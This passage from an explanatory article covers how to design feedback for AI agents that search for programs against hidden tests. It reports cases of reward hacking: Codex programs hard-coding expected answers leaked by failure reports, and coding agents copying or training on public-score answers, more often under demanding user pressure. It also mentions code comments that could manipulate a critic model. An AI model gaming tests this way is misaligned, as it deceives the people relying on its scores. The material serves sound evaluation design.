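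GEPA's results are easier to trust on this point because its average scores come from test questions not used in the search, and the questions that supplied written feedback were separate from those used for selection. The researchers also found that the gap between validation and test scores for GEPA's instructions was smaller than they expected from earlier work. Prompts written using detailed feedback on one set of questions still worked on another.

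## Giving back useful detail, and testing the choice

A designer can give back some of the withheld detail in several ways, which differ in the resources they require and in how much they reveal about the hidden tests.

### Full detail on visible tests, a score on hidden ones

The simplest way to give useful feedback is to return full detail on the visible tests and only an aggregate score for the hidden ones. If the visible tests don't count towards the score, storing their answers in a lookup table doesn't raise it.

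*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Meta, whose agents write machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. An agent gets 80% of the labelled data and can read every error message while debugging on it. When the agent submits a program, software outside its control runs the program on another 10% and returns only the score. After the search, the system picks its final entry by the scores on the remaining 10%, which the search did not use.

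With this protocol, the average entry ranked at the 72nd percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and at the 76th after 72 hours. Without it, the average stayed at about the 56th or 57th percentile. But the agents without the protocol also chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so the two versions differed in much more than what was hidden. Picking the final entry by the search scores instead of the unused 10% made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier systems suffered from noisy scoring, such as lucky data splits, and not from memorised data. Their result is therefore mainly evidence for using a fixed scorer that the agents do not control.

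*EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve programs that act in simulated environments, is stricter. An agent has a budget of 128 training episodes and receives no hidden scores during the search. Afterwards the server runs every working version on 16 hidden cases, picks the best, and measures it on 32 others. The server makes this choice only once, so the choice leaks very little about the hidden cases. But the agent has to judge its progress entirely from the training episodes.

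Visible tests can also supply information that belongs in the task description. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents a series of requests for the same software. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher on new requests when they could read the tests for earlier ones, even though the tests for the new features stayed hidden. The paper suggests that the visible tests helped the agents avoid breaking old features and showed them names, function signatures and conventions that the next request assumed. A designer can put the names and signatures in the task description without revealing any test.

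### Tests that the model writes itself

A model that can run code can also test its program on inputs it generates, if the task description describes the inputs. Peng and colleagues state in their bin-packing description that each sequence has 120 items, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and that each bin holds 150. A model can generate thousands of such sequences without access to the 100 hidden ones.

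To measure how much this helps, Peng and colleagues ran AgenticEvolve with and without experiments. With experiments, an agent could run up to ten analysis scripts before each submission. Every run evaluated the starting program and 90 candidates. The table gives averages over five runs. The bin-packing results are the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a theoretical minimum, and the scheduling results are the delay relative to a reference rule, so lower is better for both.

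| Task and model | Hidden instances, with / without experiments | New instances, with / without | Model cost per run, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42 / 5.54 | 3.72 / 5.69 | $1.08 / $0.42 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46 / 6.30 | 4.72 / 6.37 | $4.48 / $0.56 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70 / 5.98 | 3.98 / 6.08 | $3.69 / $0.34 |
| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.840 / 0.970 | 0.846 / 0.974 | $0.60 / $0.10 |
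| Scheduling, GLM | 0.847 / 0.928 | 0.863 / 0.952 | $1.47 / $0.14 |
| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.820 / 0.981 | 0.841 / 0.978 | $1.72 / $0.13 |

Every average was better with experiments, including on new instances, where all six differences were statistically significant. Without experiments, the GLM agents in bin packing barely improved on the starting rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Their programs averaged 6.37% on new sequences, compared with 6.39% for that rule.

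Both versions received the same feedback from the scorer, and neither had access to the tests. The comparison therefore shows that experiments can compensate for sparse feedback, but not how much hiding the tests hurts performance.

Runs with experiments cost between 2.6 and 13 times as much in model fees. At equal spending, they still gave better results in bin packing. In scheduling, the agents without experiments improved early at low cost, and with DeepSeek and GLM the agents with experiments had to spend more than the cost of a complete run without experiments to catch up. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the agents without experiments could close the gap by running more evaluations until they had spent the same total. If each evaluation takes hours of computing, model fees matter less and experiments are better value.

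One agent's first bin-packing submission shows what it could learn without the scorer. The agent generated 400 sequences and checked that the starting rule did about as badly on them as on the hidden ones, at 6.46% against 6.55%. It found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item can fill. It then estimated $U(L)$, the space that a bin with $L$ units left will eventually waste. Adding an item of size $s$ changes the expected waste from $U(L)$ to $U(L-s)$, so the new rule picks the bin with the largest reduction,

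$$U(L) - U(L-s).$$

The agent tuned the values of $U$ until the rule scored between 5.4% and 5.7% on its own sequences. The rule scored 5.39% on the hidden sequences. This took ten analyses, two of which ran out of time, but only one submission.

In the equation-discovery searches, where agents could analyse the training data, experiments even reduced the total cost. Over twelve problems, the agents with experiments spent $6.54 and recovered eleven equations, counting those with negligible extra terms, in 316 evaluations. The agents without experiments spent $12.12 and recovered six in 3,988 evaluations. This comparison is less reliable because each version ran only once per problem and only the agents without experiments had the restricted error reports.

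Tests that the model writes itself require an accurate description of the inputs and a way to grade the results. Grading is easy in bin packing, where a script can count the bins. For the coin problem, the model would need a slow but reliable reference program that supplies the right answers, such as one that tries every combination of coins. If the model has misunderstood the task, its solution and the reference program may make the same mistake, and the only sign of it will be a low hidden score.

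### Critiques from a component that sees the hidden tests

A separate component can read the hidden tests and turn failures into advice. Suppose the coin program returns 12 for 25 cents instead of 13. The critique "the program seems to ignore the largest coin" helps with every larger amount too, but "the result for 25 cents is one too low" reveals the expected answer, because the model can run its program, get 12, and add one.

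The component leaks less if it can only choose from a fixed list of categories. Suppose 150 hidden tests fall into five categories of 30, such as very small amounts and very large ones. Reporting the pass count for each category can convey 24.8 bits, compared with 7.2 bits for a single count over all 150 tests. Naming only the weakest category conveys at most 2.3 bits and still shows the model which kind of test to work on. The categories can't be too small, because the pass count for a category with one test is that test's result.

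Free text is riskier, and even a routine failure report can contain the answers. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked agents to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran someone recited from an error-filled speech transcript. After each failure, the report printed the expected verse numbers. The final programs from Codex's three runs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's programs contained none. One of the Codex programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse.

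The researchers then removed the expected verses from the report, moved 107 of the 258 recordings to a held-out set, told the agents about that set, and isolated the runs from one another. No program from the new runs contained a hard-coded verse number. The researchers acknowledge that, because they made all four changes at once, the study cannot show how much the shorter report contributed.

Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend that failure reports include inputs and the program's own predictions but never the correct labels. This works best when there are many possible answers, as with thousands of verses. On a yes-or-no test, reporting that "yes" was wrong reveals that the answer is "no". Inputs alone can also be enough to find the answers, as they were for the agent that got them from GCC.

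If a language model writes the critiques, a candidate's code might contain a comment that could influence it, such as a request to list all expected outputs. Searching the critiques for text from the hidden tests would catch a copied answer, but it would miss a hint such as "one too low", which contains no test data.

A critic can also work without seeing the hidden tests, and it can't reveal hidden answers that were never in its input. In ShinkaEvolve, described by Lange and colleagues, a language model regularly summarises recent programs and their results and adds recommendations to the prompt.

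When a generator produces the tests, the scorer can also respond to a failure on a hidden test by generating new tests of the same category until the program fails one, then revealing that one completely. This gives the model a concrete input and answer for debugging, and reveals little about the hidden test beyond its category.

### A limited number of reveals

A designer could also allow a fixed number of complete failure reports on hidden tests, say ten per search. This helps when a program has a bug that no visible test triggers, but the model can special-case each revealed test. With 150 hidden tests, ten memorised answers can raise the pass rate by 6.7 percentage points, so a revealed test should no longer count towards the score.

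Removing only failed tests inflates the score. If a program passes 75 of 150 tests and the scorer removes ten that it fails, its pass rate rises from 50% to 53.6% although the program hasn't changed. The remaining tests are also weighted towards what this program already does well.

A separate reserve of tests avoids both problems. When the model requests a reveal, the scorer runs the program on random tests from the reserve until the program fails one, then reveals that test. If the program passes half of all tests, ten reveals use up about 20 reserve tests. The 150 hidden tests remain a fair sample.

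### Dividing 200 tests

Suppose a designer has 200 tests drawn at random from the inputs the program will have to handle. One reasonable division is:

| Number of tests | Purpose | What the generating model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Debugging | Inputs, expected outputs, results and error text |
| 150 | Scoring during the search | The best pass rate so far, rounded to the nearest 5 points |
| 30 | Final check | Nothing |

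The scorer releases a new number only when the rounded pass rate improves, as in the version of the Ladder without a separate margin. A program that passes 75 of the 150 hidden tests scores 50%. The model receives 55% once a program passes 79 tests, and 60% once a program passes 87.

Rounding to 5 points discards little reliable information about how good a program is, because 150 tests can't measure that very precisely anyway. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error is

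$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4 points, while rounding changes the score by at most 2.5 points.

Rounding does more harm when the model compares a program with its parent, since both run on the same tests. If an edit fixes six tests and breaks none, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. If each changed result were equally likely to be a fix or a break, all six would be fixes only 1 time in 64. Yet the pass rate rises by only 4 points, and the scorer may not report the gain. The model would then have to confirm such small improvements on the visible tests or on tests of its own.

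The selection rule should also use the released scores, with the visible results breaking ties. The formal guarantee is still weak with so few tests. For 100 rounds, the counting argument only limits the held-out gap to at most 0.43. This division makes it harder to extract answers, but it cannot rule out substantial overfitting.

The 30 final tests can detect only large problems, such as a lookup table, which would fail nearly all of them. If a program's true pass rate is 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 66% and 94%. A program that passes 80% of the 150 hidden tests would have to score about 16 points lower on the final tests for the difference to be statistically significant. A bug that affects 5% of inputs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of the 30 tests.

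A larger final set can have the same weakness if an important kind of input is rare. Askarbekuly and colleagues' 107 held-out recordings included only two with no recitation, both of which the program was supposed to reject. One Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error score. That mistake explains why Codex had a worse average error on the held-out recordings than Claude Code, 0.251 against 0.121. Codex did better on the rest of the score, with 0.085 against 0.121.

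If a generator can produce more tests, the final set should be much larger. With 400 tests, the standard error at an 80% pass rate is 2 percentage points. The designer should use the final tests only once. If the designer changes the search after a disappointing result and then checks the new program on the same 30 tests, those tests become part of the search.

### Comparing levels of detail

The best level of detail depends on the task and the model, and a designer can look for it by running the same search with different feedback. For the hidden tests, one set of runs might return only "better" or "not better", another the rounded best score, another the exact pass count, and another the result of each test. A final set could add the failing inputs and expected outputs. The visible tests, model, instructions and selection rule should stay the same throughout.

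Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once, and changing one at a time would show the effect of each. They suggest a follow-up that varies only whether the agents know about the held-out set. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions, or 48 runs at three per version. A smaller experiment could use four versions, combining sparse or detailed feedback with permission or no permission to run experiments. It would show whether agents that write their own tests still benefit from seeing the scorer's tests.

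The designer should give all versions the same evaluation budget, but should also record their costs, because detailed feedback makes prompts longer. The runs also have to be long enough to show special-casing that develops late. In the Quran searches, Codex was only modestly ahead of Claude Code after 13 experiments, and a comparison that ended there would have missed most of Codex's special-casing.

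Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. With three runs per version, a rank test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other. With five runs each, the same separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008. Comparing exploit rates takes more runs, because finding exploits in three of five runs of one version and none of five runs of the other gives a p-value of about 0.17.

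The main measure should be the held-out score, since the search is meant to produce a program that works on new inputs. A search with a larger held-out gap can still produce the better program. If detailed feedback leads to 90% on the search tests and 80% on held-out ones, while coarse feedback leads to 75% and 73%, detailed feedback has the larger gap but the better program. Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap from the visible score. When hidden scores guide the search, the designer should also calculate it from the hidden score, because the visible score alone would miss overfitting to the hidden tests.

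The designer should also record the round in which the first confirmed exploit occurred. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that an evaluation should establish what information it exposed, whether that changed the agent's behaviour, and how much it inflated the score. Varying the feedback controls the exposure, the first exploit shows that behaviour changed, and the held-out gap estimates the inflation.

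### Timing the first exploit

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows models up to three tests per programming problem and hides the rest. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just have an ordinary bug, so the paper counts only confirmed cheating. It reports this as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear perfectly honest.

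To measure timing, the designer should also record failed attempts, because Gabor and colleagues found that agents sometimes try to game the tests and still fail the visible ones. Someone has to check all the candidates, not just the best one, preferably without knowing which feedback each run received. Adding a few tests that contradict the task, as in ImpossibleBench, would make some exploits easier to spot, though it could also provoke them.

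Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) show how to measure the timing on a large scale in *Chasing the Public Score*. They ran each of 13 coding agents three times on each of 34 machine-learning tasks based on Kaggle competitions, producing 1,326 trajectories. The agents could read the right answers in the data used for the public score. In each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the latest public score and demanded a better one. GPT-5 mini checked the code from every round, and GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged rounds.

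Exploits appeared in 403 runs, spread over all 34 tasks. In most of the exploitative rounds, the agents trained on the public answers or copied them into their predictions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92% of a sample of 214 rounds. It wrongly flagged two rounds and missed 15 exploits, so the recorded first exploit may sometimes be later than the real one.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how much pressure the user applied. They used three tasks and four agents, with one run of each combination, so each row of the table summarises 12 runs.

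| Tone of the user's messages | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of the first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Demanding | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

The drop from 19.67 to 4.08 is large, but the reversal with abusive messages could easily be chance with so few runs. The experiment varied pressure rather than feedback detail, and the agents could read the public answers under all four conditions, so the results do not show whether coarser feedback would delay exploits. The same measure would work for testing that.

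Averaging the first-exploit round is difficult because a run that ends without an exploit doesn't have one. Counting it as 30 understates how long the agent would have gone without an exploit, and leaving the run out makes that version look worse than it is. The share of runs with an exploit by round 5, 10 or 20 avoids this problem.

The wording of the instructions can also easily outweigh the effect of feedback. In the same 12 combinations of task and agent, all 12 runs contained an exploit under the default instructions, but only one did when the instructions explicitly forbade using the public answers for training, tuning or prediction. A comparison of feedback levels should include such a prohibition in every version, since a designer would want it in the real search.
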